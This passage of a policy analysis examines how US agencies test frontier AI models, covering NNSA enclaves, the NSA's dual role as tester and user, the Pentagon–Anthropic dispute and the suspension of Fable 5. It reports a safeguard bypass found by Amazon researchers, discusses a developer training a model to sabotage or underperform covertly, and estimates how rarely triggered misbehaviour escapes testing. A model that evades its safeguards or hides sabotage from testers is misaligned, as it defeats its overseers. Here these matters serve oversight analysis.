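The most complete option is a secure enclave, an isolated computer system where cleared staff can run the model against the real questions. NNSA's Top Secret environment for Claude was an enclave of this kind. An enclave lets a private company take part in a classified test rather than replacing the test. In principle, the government can keep its questions from the developer while the developer keeps control of its weights, but the answers stay inside the enclave.

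| Method | What an outsider can verify | What an outsider must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy questions | Questions, grading and scores, if the tester publishes them | That the scores predict performance on the secret steps |
| Verdict from cleared graders | Which agency gave the verdict, and on which model | The questions, the grading and the pass mark |
| Indicator list | Almost nothing, though a developer can check its own filter against the list | That the list covers the important signs |
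| Secure enclave | That a test took place, if someone announces it | The whole test and its result |

The methods that measure the most are therefore the hardest for outsiders to check. An agency could reduce this problem slightly by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its questions, answers and pass mark before a test. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about them, but a cleared inspector could later use it to confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the result, though not that the questions were good.

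Zhang and Henderson also warn that private conversations with the government may work for a handful of large developers but not for the smaller ones that will eventually reach the same level of ability. They recommend clear thresholds and a regular process for government evaluation. They are especially concerned about models with published weights, because a developer cannot take back a secret once people have downloaded the weights.

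### The best-qualified tester owns the weapons

People learn nuclear secrets mainly by working on nuclear weapons, so the most competent American tester is NNSA, whose own laboratories use frontier models. Moving the test to CAISI would put more distance between the tester and the military customer, but CAISI would have to borrow graders from the Energy Department or accept errors like those of the uncleared grader. UK AISI has a milder version of this problem because it relies on Dstl for chemical and biological expertise, but universities also employ many chemists and biologists who could grade a test.

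The Energy Department also controls most of what the public can learn about the test. It decides which nuclear information is secret, though it shares some decisions with the Defense Department when the information concerns the military use of weapons. If someone requests a test report under freedom-of-information law, one Energy Department official decides whether to withhold the Restricted Data in it, and another hears the final appeal within the government. Both officials have some separation from NNSA because they work outside it, but they answer to the same energy secretary as NNSA does.

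Weapons scientists may still report results that their employer dislikes. In the *Progressive* case, the magazine's lawyers had no expert with direct knowledge of weapon design until Ray Kidder, a designer at Livermore, unexpectedly came forward. His classified knowledge made him useful to the defence, and he disputed the government's technical claims in sworn statements even though the department he was contradicting funded his laboratory.

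Kidder's help still had limits, because the most important statements in the case were secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read them but could not tell their clients what was in them. Morland and his editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could publish. An outside expert who accepts a clearance to check NNSA's tests would face the same restrictions, and could find a serious mistake without being free to describe it in public.

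## The National Security Agency as evaluator and user of frontier models

Two documents that President Trump signed in June 2026 make the NSA's director responsible for both testing frontier models and using them. The director helps build the government's secret test of hacking ability and makes the final decision on which models count as dangerous under it. Trump also told the NSA to adopt the best models quickly. The agency both breaks into foreign networks and protects American military ones, so it could either exploit a software flaw that a model finds or get the flaw fixed.

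### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump first rejected a stricter draft of the order. In May he cancelled a signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to begin, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times reprint. A later reprint in the same newspaper, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), reported that the draft included a 90-day review. David Sacks, who had run the White House's AI policy, was among those who persuaded Trump that this would help Chinese competitors. The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has a voluntary period of up to 30 days.

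Section 3(a) requires a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Three officials share the work: the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA Director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The NSA Director determines which models are covered, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's head, none of whom has a veto. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role in the programme, and the order does not name CAISI.

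The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. Section 3(a) first directs officials to "determine the threshold", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director. On a literal reading, the director sets the threshold, while section 3(b) leaves "the Federal Government" to judge whether a particular model reaches it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* took the sentence to mean that the director decides which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, concluded that the director does both. The director probably does both in practice, because the NSA helps to build the benchmark and the order gives no other named official the power to apply it.

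Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework whose terms remain secret. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. A public release may come well after this limited one.

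The order does not require the government to use this early access only for testing. It calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, so a developer could limit the government to evaluating the model or agree to broader use. An NSA analyst who tried an unreleased model on a real intelligence problem would not obviously break any rule in the order itself.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory system of licences, permits or clearance before release. This does not rule out other government interference. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. Section 5 also prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order, so a developer could not sue under it to challenge the NSA's classification of its model.

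The benchmark covers only cyber capability, but in August officials told leading developers that the government would also check whether new models could help make biological weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They exempted open models, which anyone can download and modify. An executive briefed on the policy objected that open models can be just as dangerous.

The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that major developers could decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, and that 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets, and the research service found it unclear who should do the technical benchmarking and with what resources.

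### The memorandum on adopting AI

On 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (The White House, 2026). It directs the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national-security role to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

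The table puts the two documents together. It includes only the clauses that give the NSA work to do or a model to use.

| Clause | What it provides | The NSA's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order, 2(d) | A clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs | Helps to set it up, with the Treasury and CISA |
| Order, 3(a) | The classified benchmark and the threshold | Tester and standard-setter |
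| Order, 3(b) | Up to 30 days of early access | Likely recipient, as part of the federal government |
| Memorandum, 2(a) | The most advanced models for national-security staff | User |
| Memorandum, 4(c) | Joint red-teaming and security research with companies | Partner of the developers, through its AI Security Center |
| Memorandum, 4(f) | Exchanges through which agencies share models and data | Supplier to other users |
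| Memorandum, 5(f) | Standard methods for TEVV, the checks a buyer makes | Author, with the director of national intelligence |

The conflict is sharpest between section 3(a) of the order and section 2(a) of the memorandum. A careful evaluation takes time, and the director has instructions to avoid delay. A director who found a model dangerous could still give it to NSA analysts, because designating a model as covered mainly affects when other people get it and does not stop the government from using it.

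Section 5(f) requires the NSA to write the methods that national-security agencies will use to check the models they buy, so the NSA will in effect evaluate its own purchases by rules it wrote. As a check, the memorandum required that the methods, due by early October 2026, go to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director before publication. Neither official buys models for the military, but both work in a White House that wants faster adoption.

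Section 2(c) could also make it harder to act on a bad test result. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The purpose is to stop a supplier from switching off a tool in wartime. But if tests revealed a serious fault in a model the NSA already used, the developer might need the consent of national-security officials to repair or withdraw the NSA's copy, and the NSA could be among those reluctant to give it.

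### The models the NSA uses

Anthropic's Mythos is the only frontier model that several news organisations have reported the NSA using. According to a May article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the NSA to keep using the company's model. Anthropic and the government were then finalising a classified contract that barred the use of the model on Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had demanded and Anthropic had resisted.

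By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. Officials told the New York Times that the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials had argued that repairing the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting off the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

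It is less certain that the NSA has used the model to attack anyone. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, Mythos was powering offensive operations. But Tom's Hardware reported that the newspaper's sources did not know whether the Anthropic engineers at the agency were helping with active operations or only adapting the model and advising on its use. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) also treated offensive use as unconfirmed.

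Testing a model and using it may not be very different inside the NSA. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was running tests to measure whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. These tests are a highly realistic capability evaluation, and they address the question that UK AISI left open about well-defended systems. A military customer would also run such tests before using a new weapon. The same staff could therefore produce a single result that the government treats as evidence of danger and the NSA treats as evidence that the model works.

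Much less is public about other suppliers. In May, OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA, so the agency needed a separate agreement to use the company's technology. It also lacked suitable hardware, because the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which were scarce on the intelligence agencies' classified networks. The shortage hampered both testing and use of these models, while Mythos could run on older chips. So shortly before Trump gave the NSA its benchmarking role, the agency was much better able to examine Mythos, which it was already using, than a leading rival model. Any comparison made under those conditions would have been uneven, even if every tester was scrupulous. By August, Nextgov's sister publication Defense One had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were available to federal customers, but it did not establish that the NSA used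 them.

The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, though Congress still had to consent. It moved $800 million from other purposes to get some computing power sooner. The New York Times also reported in August that the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had spent billions on AI. That total covered both weapons that need less human control and tests of military networks and nuclear codes. None of these figures isolates what the NSA spends on evaluating frontier models. Evaluators and users would share the chips, so even a complete budget might not separate spending on evaluation from spending on use.

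### How the test programme has worked

The benchmark and the voluntary framework were due by 1 August. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not name the companies it was talking to or the models it used, or say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running.

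Kosiba's "access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's own service, runs a copy on a government network, or receives one to test the security of classified systems. He was speaking about a voluntary testing programme, but he also described how the agency was "leveraging technology today", with people checking the output for compliance with surveillance law. He does not seem to have separated testing from use. In September the agency's cybersecurity chief spoke only about using AI, predicting that analysts would be able to finish work that now takes days or weeks in much less time (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

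An agency has good reason to want access to every model, whether it is testing or using them. Uren (2026) argued in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command need models from all American developers because nobody can predict which company will lead next. The NSA experienced the risk of relying on one supplier on a small scale when parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, a later version, during the export-control dispute.

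The fullest account of the programme's effects is *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He also reports that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", which he does not name, and that its reasons for keeping this secret were unclear.

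If he is right, the nominally voluntary programme is largely compulsory in practice. VandeHei did not describe how the rejections took effect. Officials may have relied on other legal powers, as they did with export controls, or companies may have agreed to wait because they did not want to offend a regulator and possible customer. He attributed the rejections to the administration, not specifically to the NSA. His report is good evidence that the tests have consequences, but it is no evidence that the NSA slowed a model for the sake of its own operations. VandeHei approved of the policy, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

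### Repairing a flaw or keeping it

Cyber testing creates a conflict that nuclear or biological testing does not. Suppose an NSA evaluator gives an unreleased model the code of a popular operating system, and the model finds an unknown flaw. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, millions of users become safer. If it keeps the flaw secret, its own operators can use it to enter foreign computers, but users stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

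The US government has for years had a procedure, the vulnerabilities equities process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for its own use. Under the public charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should disclose a flaw unless they can show an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

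An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat, which notifies other interested agencies. Their representatives sit on an Equities Review Board and discuss how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. The board then decides whether to tell the manufacturer or restrict the information, and it reconsiders restricted flaws every year. The NSA does not decide alone, because the board includes civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury. But the NSA runs the secretariat and is one of the agencies most likely to want to keep a flaw secret.

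The process probably applies to flaws that the NSA finds while testing a model. The charter covers cases in which the government "obtains knowledge" of newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, whether a person or a model found them. Neither the June order nor the public text of the memorandum mentions the process, so neither exempts AI tests from it.

Several kinds of test result would still fall outside the board's review. A benchmark built from old flaws or artificial networks may measure a model's skill without uncovering anything new to repair. The score itself, such as breaking into eight of ten hardened networks, is not a flaw in any product, so the board would have nothing to consider. The charter also allows for restrictions arising from partner agreements or sensitive operations. A developer's nondisclosure terms under section 3(b) might count as such an agreement, though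 no public document settles this.

The process also does not cover a flaw that only the company knows about. If Anthropic's staff find a flaw at their own offices, the company decides whom to tell. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) observed that Anthropic had in practice behaved like a regulator with Mythos by choosing who received access and quietly coordinating with a small group of firms. The process should apply if Anthropic's staff find a flaw while working inside the NSA, because the government then knows about it. But the engineers may be unable to warn the manufacturer themselves, because the discovery could be classified.

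The order's clearinghouse favours repair, since its job is to find and confirm flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches, and the Treasury secretary leads it. But the order does not require the NSA to report every flaw it finds during benchmarking to the clearinghouse, and a conflict of interest would matter most for the flaws it can withhold.

Frontier models also change how long a flaw stays secret. If *m* other groups each have a chance *r* of finding it in any month, the chance that none has found it after *t* months is (1 − *r*)<sup>*mt*</sup>. In an invented example with five groups and a monthly chance of 1%, the flaw has a 55% chance of staying secret for a year. If better models raise each group's monthly chance to 5%, the flaw has less than a 5% chance of staying secret that long. Widespread access to good models therefore strengthens the case for disclosure, because others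 will soon find the flaws the NSA keeps secret.

Early access briefly has the opposite effect. While the NSA has a new model and its rivals do not, their monthly chance stays at 1%, and a flaw the model finds has about a 95% chance of surviving the 30 days. An agency with operations to run would want to use such flaws quickly and might welcome a longer delay before release, while the owners of vulnerable systems need that month for repairs. The number of flaws the NSA passes on determines whether the 30 days mainly protect the public or mainly help the agency, and the order does not require it to publish that number.

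### The pause in code-breaking research

The hardest test of these incentives so far has been progress in mathematics. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, which protects banking, messages and most other internet traffic. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause.

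All three did, according to two sources quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. The sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have American security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, make it harder for commercial users to search for weaknesses with AI, and give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

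The NSA is America's main code-breaking agency, so a right to the first look would give an intelligence customer what it wants. The government would also learn of each weakness, which should trigger the vulnerabilities equities process. Officials also have a defensive reason for the rule. They feared that China could steal unfinished work from the companies, and a weakness in widely used encryption could take years to repair everywhere. Either motive would lead to the same pause and proposed rules, so it is impossible to tell from the proposals alone which mattered more.

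The agency's behaviour in December is better evidence. On 2 December the NSA and American technology firms announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed. The NSA also issued guidance on moving to stronger ones, and Google and Mozilla sped up their own changes. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. An agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had a strong reason to stay quiet. But researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses independently, so the NSA could not have counted on keeping them secret for long, which makes the announcement weaker evidence of its motives.

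OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's control and called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by almost two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Some cryptographers from other countries also risked having the government classify their discoveries and forbid them to read their own work.

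Soghoian's argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a short delay. A few months could be enough for browser makers and banks to install better encryption, but only if they know they should, so the case for the pause depends on the NSA's public warning.

### Expertise and the problem of a single judge

The main argument for the NSA is that it knows how to break into computers. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, with tools the government has long kept secret. CAISI has a small budget and would need years to build anything comparable, and it might not be able to hire the people it needs.

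The NSA can also use secret information in its tests. It knows which defences American military networks rely on and which techniques foreign hackers use, and it can run a model against both in isolated computer systems, although the chip shortage showed that its computing resources are limited. Storing model details and threat data together would also create a tempting target for foreign spies, as the Congressional Research Service warned.

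Disclosure is also a hazard, because detailed results would show attackers which model to steal and which kinds of network it could defeat. But this justifies withholding only part of a test. UK AISI works with intelligence officers and still publishes success rates for named models on multi-step attacks, apparently without much harm. The NSA could probably release the number of models it has tested, or how many crossed the threshold, without helping an attacker.

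The best-developed objection, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA Director both sets the standard and verifies whether a model meets it, and nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch a mistake. The federation wants research centres already sponsored by the Defense Department to do the assessments. It also objects that the government has no published criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a rejected company cannot tell whether it was treated fairly.

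This objection would hold even if the NSA had never used an AI model. An honest director could choose a poor threshold, apply it faithfully and never learn of the mistake. Suppose the benchmark did not cover attacks on industrial control systems, which run power stations and waterworks. A model that excelled at such attacks could score below the threshold and so appear safe. The officials whom the director must consult could raise the problem only if they knew enough about the classified benchmark to notice it.

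Regulators often write a rule and then apply it, as defenders of the arrangement can point out. Aviation and medicines agencies do both, but they usually publish their standards, and the companies they regulate can challenge a decision. Under Executive Order 14409, the threshold is secret, and the developer sees the assessment only "as appropriate" and has no right of appeal.

The NSA's interest as a user makes the problem worse, probably by encouraging the agency to set a low threshold rather than a lenient one. Its deputy director wants all the models, and a low threshold brings more of them into the programme, where each one may come with up to 30 days of early access. The agency loases almost nothing by setting it low, because a designation does not restrict its own use. Developers can decline to take part, which would be a useful limit if the programme is as voluntary as the order provides,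 but a much weaker one if officials can slow or reject a model anyway, as VandeHei reported.

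## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and its effect on testing

Anthropic was giving another government office access to its models for testing when its sales talks with the Pentagon collapsed in February 2026. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. The official who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic was also negotiating the company's contract. Most of the known government testing of Claude continued after the dispute, though the nuclear tests may have stopped.

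### From contract talks to court

Anthropic's terms for the armed forces were looser than its public ones. They allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the facts neither side disputed.

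Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. The Pentagon could have tested the claim about reliability, but neither side has published a test that would settle it.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon formalised the designation on 3 March and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

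The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the first statute covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to buy from other suppliers.

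The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The government argued that the California decision did not affect the separate designation under this law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending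 when he wrote on 20 November, so the designation under the 2018 law apparently still stood at the start of December.

### A developer's influence as a security risk

The appeals majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in its summary of the ruling that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

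That argument starts with training, when a developer decides what a model will do and what it will refuse. Outsiders cannot reliably read those decisions from the model's weights, and each new version completely replaces the old one. A company that objected to some military use could therefore train the next version to perform badly at it, and the Pentagon might not notice. Government lawyers warned in the California case that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance".

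Safety testing is complicated by the fact that developers also use training to repair dangerous models. When a test shows that a model helps with something harmful, the developer usually retrains it or adds a filter. To the buyer, the supplier is altering a part that soldiers depend on. Under the government's argument, safeguards therefore become a supply problem, and the main issue is who controls a change rather than whether it makes the model safer.

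The government has a serious point about the limits of testing. For illustration, suppose a sabotaged model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of triggering the misbehavior, and would need about three million for a 95% chance. A buyer that cannot get enough assurance from tests has to rely partly on trust, and an army can reasonably prefer a supplier that doesn't object to its work.

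Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, also had specific complaints. He said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time when they wanted an exception to one of its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation because it did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

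But the argument about hidden changes applies to every AI developer. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic also gave undisputed evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a copy running on military systems, and the Pentagon stopped relying on its earlier claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. That left only the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own conduct. Hegseth had considered forcing the company to supply Claude, and the day after the formal designation Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here" to a deal.

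Michael's role in the case raises the most serious concern about independence. While he was negotiating the contract, he also wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. Pentagon regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said a reorganisation had moved the work to his office, but Lin found no sign that anyone had amended the regulations.

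The Pentagon had test procedures it could have used. Before each new Claude model went into use, the department and outside cloud companies tested it with prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with people's. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Lin found nothing in the record to explain why the tests would miss hidden changes.

This is stronger evidence of a customer's interest affecting an official judgement than anything known about CAISI, NNSA or the NSA. But Michael was judging a supplier's trustworthiness, and no one has shown that he or anyone else changed a capability evaluation's score. Two appeals judges also found the Pentagon's reasons good enough.

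The case also gives developers a reason to keep bad results quiet. Anthropic told the Pentagon privately for months that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and the talks stayed polite. In Lin's reading, the company was punished for arguing its case in public. Another developer that found a serious weakness in its model might conclude that it can safely tell only a military customer.

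### What happened to the tests

Trump's order of 27 February told agencies to stop all "use" of Anthropic's technology and made no exception for testing. Agencies applied it unevenly.

| Agency | After the order | Known basis for continuing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Reportedly tested Mythos in April; tested Fable 5's safeguards in June | No published exemption |
| NNSA | Paused work that used Claude; unclear whether red-teaming stopped | None known |
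| NSA | Used Mythos Preview by April and later tested it on hard targets | White House approval |
| Rest of the Pentagon | Began moving to other suppliers | A transition period of about six months |

Some Commerce Department offices removed Anthropic's products in early March. But Axios reported in April that CAISI was testing Mythos, so any break in its work on Anthropic's models was short. An office can take Claude off its employees' computers and still examine it under a testing agreement. The dispute probably harmed CAISI more by contributing to Collin Burns losing the director's job than by interrupting its testing.

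The most worrying gap is in nuclear testing. On 2 March NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Taken literally, the instruction covered red-teaming, because testers have to use the model, but it may have been aimed only at the laboratories' ordinary use of Claude. Lin's March injunction stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order, and in August she found the Energy Department's instructions unlawful, but neither ruling required NNSA to start testing again. Nobody has said publicly whether NNSA has resumed the tests.

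Anthropic apparently dropped the nuclear thresholds from its safety policy on 24 February, three days before Trump's order, so the order does not explain that change. The order could explain why the company's May system card had no nuclear section. If the tests did stop, Claude lost its best-qualified outside tester because of a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The NSA fared best. The White House let it keep Mythos because the model ran on the agency's older chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Because the NSA needed the model for its work, it also kept the ability to test it. NNSA had no publicly known exemption of this kind, although its tests were meant to protect people outside the government.

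### The rule for ending contracts and its exception for tests

The June memorandum on military and intelligence AI, NSPM-11, turned the dispute into general policy. Section 3(b) directs national-security agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. Agencies can terminate for default, meaning the supplier has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors.

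The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, saw "no other interpretation" than that it referred to the company, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. He thought that if the administration lost in court, it might use the rule to cancel Anthropic's contracts again. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, thought this was unlikely to work. She read the memorandum as an attempt to avoid relying on single suppliers, and said its effect would depend on the clauses that agencies put in each contract.

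An agency head may waive the rule for up to a year when national security requires it. The listed grounds include "test and evaluation arrangements", sharing intelligence about threats, and operational needs. The agency head must report each waiver in writing within 30 days to the president's science adviser and national security adviser.

Without the exception, the government could be unable to test the models of a company it distrusted, which are the ones it should most want to test. But the exception allows testing to continue without requiring it, so an agency head who is angry with a supplier can decline to grant a waiver or let one expire. The reports go to two White House officials, and the memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public. An agency could also obtain a waiver for testing and then use the model in operations, since both are acceptable grounds for a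 waiver and the same staff may do both.

The rule probably does not cover CAISI's voluntary agreements, because it concerns contracts for national-security systems. It is more likely to cover NNSA's work with Claude on Top Secret computers, at least where Anthropic has a contract.

The phrase "pattern of conduct" could be used to pressure developers. One of the policies they must respect forbids a supplier to disable or materially change a model without the government's approval. On a strict reading, a developer that twice withdrew a model after alarming test results could have shown such a pattern. The memorandum also requires reliable and controllable systems, so a developer that supplied unsafe ones would be breaking its policies too, and agencies have to decide which failing matters more.

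### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model, evidently referring to the export controls of June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for selected organisations that defend networks. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationalities.

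The evidence came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and not from a government test. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the company took their report to officials on 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) reported that the method could be as simple as asking the model to "fix this code".

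Anthropic stated that the US government, UK AISI and other testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had known about the planned release and had not objected. Attackers keep finding new methods, so a later report can rightly overturn an earlier test, but the government has not explained what Amazon found that its own testers had missed or judged harmless.

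According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company checked Amazon's report. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the behaviour in the report gave attackers no advantage over the tools they already had.

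Anthropic's comparison does not entirely answer the government, because it covers the flaws in the report, while officials were worried about what else the same bypass might unlock in a model with Mythos's hacking skill. They said the bypass exposed dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic replied that it exposed none unique to Mythos. Testing the bypass on much harder targets could settle the disagreement, but neither side has published such a test.

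Very few people could see the evidence. Amazon and the officials had the report, and Anthropic reviewed a document that it believed to be the same one. Anthropic asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to read the document too, and she concluded that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Her account is the closest thing to an outside review, although Anthropic chose her. Amazon would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the model at all (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

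Anthropic complained that the Commerce letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government probably used a 2018 export law that lets Commerce privately tell a company it needs a licence.

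Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards, but only Anthropic's description of CAISI's findings is public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not tell from that statement what tests its own model would have to pass.

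Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied any connection. Amazon's report and the quick settlement support his denial, but rival models could do the same things, which supports the observers' suspicion. The suspension did little to help the government's own military customers. The NSA's older preview version of Mythos was believed to be unaffected, according to Breaking Defense (2026), but parts of the agency temporarily lost the newer model.

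### The buyer's questions and the safety question

In February the Pentagon objected that Anthropic's limits were too strict, and in June the Commerce Department objected that the company's safeguards were too easy to bypass. The government wanted a model that obeyed its own staff and resisted everyone else, so the two demands are compatible, but they require different tests.

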